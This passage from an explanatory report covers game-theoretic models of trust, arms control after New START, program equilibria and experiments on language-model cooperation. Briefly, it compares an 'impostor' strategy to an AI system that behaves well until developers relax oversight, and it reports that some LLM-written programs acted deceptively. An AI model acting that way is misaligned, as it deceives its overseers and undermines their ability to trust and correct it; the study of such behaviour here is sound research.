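Kydd also applies his theory to the start of the Cold War. Revisionist historians see the conflict as essentially a tragedy in which two states that wanted security frightened each other into hostility, while traditional accounts blame Soviet expansion. Kydd sides with the traditional view, interpreting the United States as a state that wanted security and was at first fairly trusting, and the Soviet Union as suspicious and probably also expansionist.

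His model implies that most conflicts are not tragic, but this does not establish whether the Cold War was. That depends on what Soviet leaders wanted. Evidence that they feared the West does not settle the question, because an expansionist state can also be afraid, and in the model an untrustworthy player defects no matter how much it trusts the other side. To support the revisionists, historians would have to show that Stalin would have preferred mutual restraint to exploiting American restraint. Rosato points out that historians still disagree about Soviet aims.

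Kydd argues that the United States could lead the Western camp only because its allies trusted it enough. He examines how it reassured Western Europeans while they argued over defence, the division of Germany and German rearmament. Slantchev thinks this argument is effective against two rival explanations: that America paid for everyone's defence, and that it bullied its allies into contributing. He finds it less clear whether the Europeans feared German revenge, a Soviet attack or an American withdrawal.

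If Kydd is right about both the start and the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union changed from one type to the other in between. His model can explain how other states come to believe such a change, but not why it happens.

### Can history test the models?

Slantchev raises the more basic problem that a theorist can explain almost any behaviour by choosing beliefs and preferences that make it part of an equilibrium. Often several equilibria are also possible under the same conditions. A match between one of them and the historical record is therefore only weak support for the theory.

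The INF Treaty shows why the reassurance game is hard to test against the historical record. If Reagan had dismissed Gorbachev's concessions, a defender of the game could have said that they were too small to show that Gorbachev could be trusted, or that Reagan's trust was too low to begin with. Nobody had measured the stakes or Reagan's level of trust beforehand, so neither explanation could have been ruled out.

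By Slantchev's account, Kydd used his models to work out what evidence to look for. He did not offer his cases as tests. This modest use of theory still directs attention to the right documents, such as private assessments of a rival written just before and just after a concession. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus go further. Before describing each case, they rate trust as low or high and each policy as more or less independent of what the other side did. But they knew the outcomes when they made these ratings. A harder test would have people rate trust from documents that stop before the outcome. It would also include peace offers that failed, because studies of successful reassurance cannot show how often similar concessions achieve nothing.

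Trust is also hard to observe. Cooperation is a poor measure of it, because good inspection reduces the trust that cooperation requires. A government that signs a treaty with good inspection may trust its rival a great deal or only a little.

In *Trusting Relationships in International Politics* (2014), Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka propose a different sign of trust. They look for states that give up their hedges, the precautions that would protect them if the other side betrayed them. In their view, a state that trusts another barely feels vulnerable to it and sees no need to hedge.

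In the threshold model, the precautions a state gives up provide a rough measure of how much it trusts its rival. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if the rival betrayed it. A state that calculates correctly will give up the precaution only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 5%. If the precaution would prevent a loss of only 4, giving it up shows only that the state thinks the chance is below 25%. A state therefore shows the most trust when it gives up a cheap precaution against a serious loss. The measure can still mislead, because a poor state may drop a precaution it cannot afford, and a trusting state may keep its army because of a third country.

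By this standard, the INF Treaty is weak evidence of trust, since both governments insisted on strict inspections. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Keating and Ruzicka describe long-established friendships, such as that between Britain and the United States. They argue that when trust is only beginning, leaders may know they are vulnerable and go ahead because they expect no harm. Wheeler and colleagues concede that Reagan and Gorbachev could not have won over the sceptics in their own governments without inspections, however much the two leaders trusted each other. A hedge may therefore reflect the sceptics' level of trust in a rival rather than the leader's.

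### Trust as a relationship

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what trust is. Kydd treats it as a probability that one state assigns to another's motives, and any competent official with the same information should reach a similar estimate. Wheeler and colleagues treat it as a state of mind that develops between particular people. Reagan, for example, wrote in his memoirs that the "chemistry" between him and Gorbachev produced something close to friendship. Keating and Ruzicka argue that trust also changes how a person sees a situation, so that they stop noticing the risk and no longer weigh it.

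If trust is a judgement about a state based on its conduct, most of it should survive a change of president, whereas much of it should disappear if it is a bond between two leaders. The pause in relations after Bush replaced Reagan fits the idea of a personal bond. But Bush may have read the same evidence more cautiously, and relations recovered within a year, which suggests that Gorbachev's conduct could persuade someone who had not shared the earlier summits with him.

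The two approaches also overlap in places. Personal contact can supply evidence about a leader's aims, and a feeling of trust comes in degrees, much like a probability. Trust that makes people stop looking for evidence is harder to fit into the model, because Bayes' rule assumes that they keep updating their beliefs.

### Arms control in late 2026

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily,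 but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China.

By autumn there was still no replacement. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing arsenals, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, according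 to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The dialogue on nuclear risks had still not begun in December, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates.

The lack of a treaty does not show that the three governments trust one another too little. The United States may have declined to extend the old limits because of China's growing forces, whatever it believed about Russia. China's stated objection concerns the terms of a deal and would make sense even if China trusted both rivals. Any of the three might also prefer an arms race it expects to win, in which case its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma and more trust would not change its choice. The models in the earlier sections have two players, and adding a third makes it even harder to infer beliefs from conduct.

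Russia's offer to keep the limits is also ambiguous. A peaceful Russia would have had reason to make it, but so would a hostile one that expected a refusal or hoped to cheat. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, so a hostile government would have given up little by keeping the limits without restoring those measures.

The Shenzhen declaration is close to pure cheap talk. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses its central statement, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, as a repeat of what Reagan and Gorbachev said in 1985. Since a peaceful government and a hostile one would both sign that statement, it should not change how much the three governments trust each other. The same would largely be true of a promise to restrict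 artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, unless they found a way to check that it was kept. They were discussing such a promise before the summit, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026).

But the 1985 statement was cheap talk too, and the INF Treaty followed two years later. In between, Gorbachev accepted inspections his own generals opposed, and then gave up missiles. Comparable evidence now would be Russia readmitting American inspectors before a new treaty required it, or China disclosing the size of its arsenal.

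## Do the models apply to populations and software agents?

Theorists also apply these models to large populations whose members meet at random, and to computer programs. In a population, nobody needs to believe anything about a particular rival. Programs can show the other side exactly how they will decide, which no government can do.

### Tipping points in a population

In a population, the threshold is the share of members who must already be conditional cooperators before cooperation earns more than defection and spreads. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation* (Kangas, 2023) models a population in which each member either plays tit for tat or always defects. Members meet in random pairs, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma until it ends at random, and then meet someone new. Over time, members switch to whichever strategy earns more.

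In the running prisoner's dilemma example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0) with a 75% chance of another round, tit for tat earns the same totals as grim trigger in this population. The tipping point is therefore 20%, the same as the belief a player needs before choosing grim trigger. Above 20%, tit for tat spreads until everyone plays it, and below 20% it dies out. Two populations with identical payoffs can therefore end up at opposite extremes if one starts at 18% and the other at 22%. Members don't need to know these shares. They only need to copy others who do better.

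Punishments and rewards move the tipping point. Applied to the running game, Kangas's formulas give:

| Measure | Size | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 20% |
| Fine for exploiting a cooperator | Half of T | 13% |
| Fine for exploiting a cooperator | All of T | 10% |
| Bonus for mutual cooperation | A quarter of the total payoff | 12.5% |
| Charge on every defector, whoever the partner is | 0.5 per partner | 10% |
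| Charge on every defector, whoever the partner is | 1 per partner | 0 |

Raising the fine has diminishing returns, and no fine can bring the tipping point to zero. When tit-for-tat players are rare, defectors mostly meet one another, so they seldom exploit anyone and seldom pay the fine. The charge, unlike the fine, also applies when two defectors meet, so a small one can be enough. A reward of the same size for every tit-for-tat player would work equally well. But someone has to identify the defectors first. Kangas gives the example of a gambler caught cheating, who has to pay more to play again.

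The model does not support Kangas's conclusion that fines can never eliminate defection. Kangas reaches it by sometimes treating the tipping point as the share of people who will go on defecting. But with a tipping point of 10%, a population that starts with 11% tit-for-tat players ends with no defectors.

### Trust as checking less often

Tit for tat requires knowing what the partner did, which can take time or money to find out. An online buyer, for example, may need time or expert help to tell whether goods are genuine. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking a partner less often once the partner has cooperated enough. An observer can measure trust in this sense without knowing what anyone believes, and can distinguish it from cooperation.

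The trusting strategy begins as tit for tat and checks the partner's move in every round, though each check lowers its own payoff. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin (three in the main analysis), the strategy cooperates without checking, except in a random quarter of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns permanently to tit for tat. The model also includes an impostor strategy, which cooperates just long enough to win trust and then always defects. The remaining strategies are tit for tat, always cooperating and always defecting.

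Suppose two players meet for 50 rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma and each check costs 0.5. Compared with checking every time, a player who relaxes after three rounds saves about 17.6 with a genuine partner. An impostor exploits her for four rounds on average instead of one, which costs her an extra 3, but she saves 2 on checks, so her net loss is only 1. Relaxing therefore pays if more than about 5% of the partners who pass the first three rounds are genuine. The cheaper the checks, the larger that share has to be:

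| Cost of one check | Saved with a genuine partner | Net loss to an impostor | Share of genuine partners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 5% |

The table also shows a weakness in the definition. When a check costs 0.5, a player should no longer check every round, even if she thinks nine out of ten partners are impostors. She checks less because of the cost, so differences in checking are good evidence of differences in trust only if the costs and payoffs are the same.

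To see which strategies last, Perret and colleagues model a population of 100 whose members tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try another strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat becomes rarer as checks become more expensive. The trusting strategy is the most common one at intermediate costs, and constant defection takes over at high costs. Adding the trusting and impostor strategies to the other three raises cooperation at every cost the researchers studied.

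They find much less effect in the stag hunt and in the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as Chicken. Players who always cooperate can survive in these games, and they never give up any of their payoff to check on the other player. Tit for tat helps cooperation get started in the stag hunt, but cooperation can then continue without it.

This changes when players sometimes defect by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players answer one mistake with a long series of retaliations, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice it. The trusting strategy then raises cooperation even in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, it helps most when players make mistakes 2 to 3% of the time. When the chance that a trusting player checks falls from 25% to 4%, cooperation rises in the stag hunt and snowdrift games but falls in the prisoner's dilemma, where impostors have more to gain.

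In this model players can never regain lost trust, and the frequency of checks does not evolve. Perret and colleagues compare the impostor to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

### Programs that read each other

Software allows a more thorough check, because one program can read another before either acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two people who each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

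If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits a different program, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once. Defecting is no longer dominant, because each player's program now affects the other's move.

The matching program requires no trust. It gets 3 against a copy of itself and 1 against a program that always defects, while always defecting would get 1 against either. Perfect inspection, which is certain to reveal cheating in time, also lowers the threshold to zero. Tennenholtz proves more generally that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to. The folk theorem is a similar result for patient players in repeated games, but programs achieve this in a single game.

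The matching program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two people who both want to cooperate will end up defecting if one of them adds a space to the text. They have to agree on the wording beforehand, even if neither doubts the other's motives. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them. Such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ, and others cannot exploit them.

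Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a simpler program. It cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

Suppose both players submit this program, with a 5% probability of cooperating outright. A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. This would never end if each program didn't have a 5% chance of cooperating without simulating anything. With that chance, the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and each earlier program does the same, back to A's. The same happens for B, so both cooperate.

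Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on average by doing so. The defector gets an average of 1.2, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. A player choosing between the two programs should submit Oesterheld's if she sees at least a 3% chance that the other player will too.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since both start from cooperation and then copy the other side. In the running game, cooperating is the best reply to his program only if it copies at least two-thirds of the time, and tit for tat likewise deters a single defection only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds. Simulation is less reliable with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a three-player example in which full cooperation is not an equilibrium for programs of this kind unless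 they share a source of random numbers.

All these results assume that the program a player reads is the one that will run, and that it will finish running. If the program's owner can replace it after the inspection or override its decision, the other player again needs to trust the owner. Governments cannot publish a complete procedure for their decisions, so the results apply to them only loosely.

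Modern AI systems are also hard to match. As Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two agents built on language models (AI systems trained to produce text) are exact copies only if they share the same model, instructions and surrounding software. Language models can, however, write short programs that read each other's code, which makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive.

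### How often language models cooperate

Many software agents learn from data instead of following a short written rule, and the way they learn can make trust harder. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) models a line of players who each decide whether to cooperate with the next one. A player has reason to cooperate only if the next player treats cooperators better than defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defections to learn from, so a learning method that favours simple predictions may predict the same response to defection as to cooperation. A player who relies on that prediction defects because she expects the same treatment either way. In this model, full cooperation under all conditions is impossible, however weak the preference for simplicity.

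In experiments with language models, researchers usually describe a game in words and ask the model for a move. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, in a single prisoner's dilemma with T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0. The five newer models almost always defected, as theory predicts for that goal. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time.

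Results vary much more in repeated games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play each other and fixed strategies in 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma used the same payoffs as this report, and the models knew it would last ten rounds.

| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
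| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% |

Backward reasoning predicts defection in every round, and GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Kreps and his co-authors model a player who behaves similarly, building a reputation and exploiting it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, though Affonso accepts that it may not have applied backward reasoning.

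Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's. A model's cooperation rate is therefore a poor guide to its successor's.

Theory also predicts less cooperation when partners change every round, because nobody can retaliate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the language models either hardly changed their behavior or cooperated more with changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones.

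The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested responded to the arrangement they played under. Across four social dilemmas, they achieved 59% of the possible gains from cooperation when they kept the same partner, between 23% and 32% when partners changed but could see each other's records, and 80% when contracts attached payments to particular moves. Most of the reasons the models gave for cooperating under these arrangements concerned their own payoff.

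### Whether language models respond to probabilities

None of these experiments uses Yoder and Haynes's design, in which students knew the exact chance that their partner was trustworthy. But several vary related information, and the models respond to some of it.

One test varied the chance of another round in the game used by Tewolde and colleagues. Raising it from 70% to 90% lowers the threshold for grim trigger, the confidence a player needs that its partner will cooperate, from 43% to 11%. Yet the models' cooperation in repeated play did not change noticeably. This could still be rational if they were already more than 43% confident that their partners would cooperate, but people with experience of such games respond to the chance of another round. Models also react to changes that should not matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that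 cooperation changes when the experimenters multiply every payoff by the same number, which does not affect the threshold.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested AI models in a game where players are told the probability of loss. Six players start with 40 each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, there is a stated probability that they lose what they have left. A player whose partners always pay 2 can keep 20 for certain by doing the same, or risk losing 40 by paying nothing. Paying leaves her better off on average only if the stated probability is above one half. Most of the AI models paid about their fair share at every probability, even at zero, when paying gained them nothing.

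Descriptions of the partner have more effect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-round prisoner's dilemma in which older models cooperated 58.5% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4% with those described as competitive. The partners followed scripts unrelated to their descriptions, so a careful player should have given the descriptions less weight as the game went on. Claude 3.5 mostly did, but GPT-4o gave the descriptions nearly as much weight as the partners' actions.

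Kundu and colleagues found the clearest sign of a threshold. They told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. In a single prisoner's dilemma, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and never at higher levels.

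A similarity score matters only to a player who takes her own choice as evidence of the other's, an inference that the standard analysis rejects. It is also unclear what the score means. Most models that calculated an expected payoff treated it as the chance that the partner would copy their move, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. On that reading, cooperating in the running game has the higher expected payoff only if the score is above 33%. If a partner who did not copy their move always made the opposite one, the threshold would be 71%. Some models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable, so the number was not the only influence on their choices.

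A model may also have a good estimate of its partner's behaviour and fail to use it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three models play repeated games against opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. The researchers could read an estimate of these probabilities from the models' internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best reply to this estimate would have earned more than the models did. Writing the estimate into the instructions changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs. The models also tended to choose whichever move was labelled "A". In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between estimates and choices largely disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

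In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) followed a small reasoning model, which writes out steps before answering, through 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured its estimate of the opponent's strategy and the move it favoured. The estimate usually settled before the move did. When uncertain, the model tended to defect.

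That habit hurt the model against tit for tat, though not against an opponent that moved at random. The model misidentified tit for tat in almost half the rounds. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly misclassified an opponent that was only retaliating as one that always defected, so it kept defecting. Two trustworthy states can get stuck in a similar cycle after a hidden error, but this model had caused much of the hostility it treated as evidence about its opponent.
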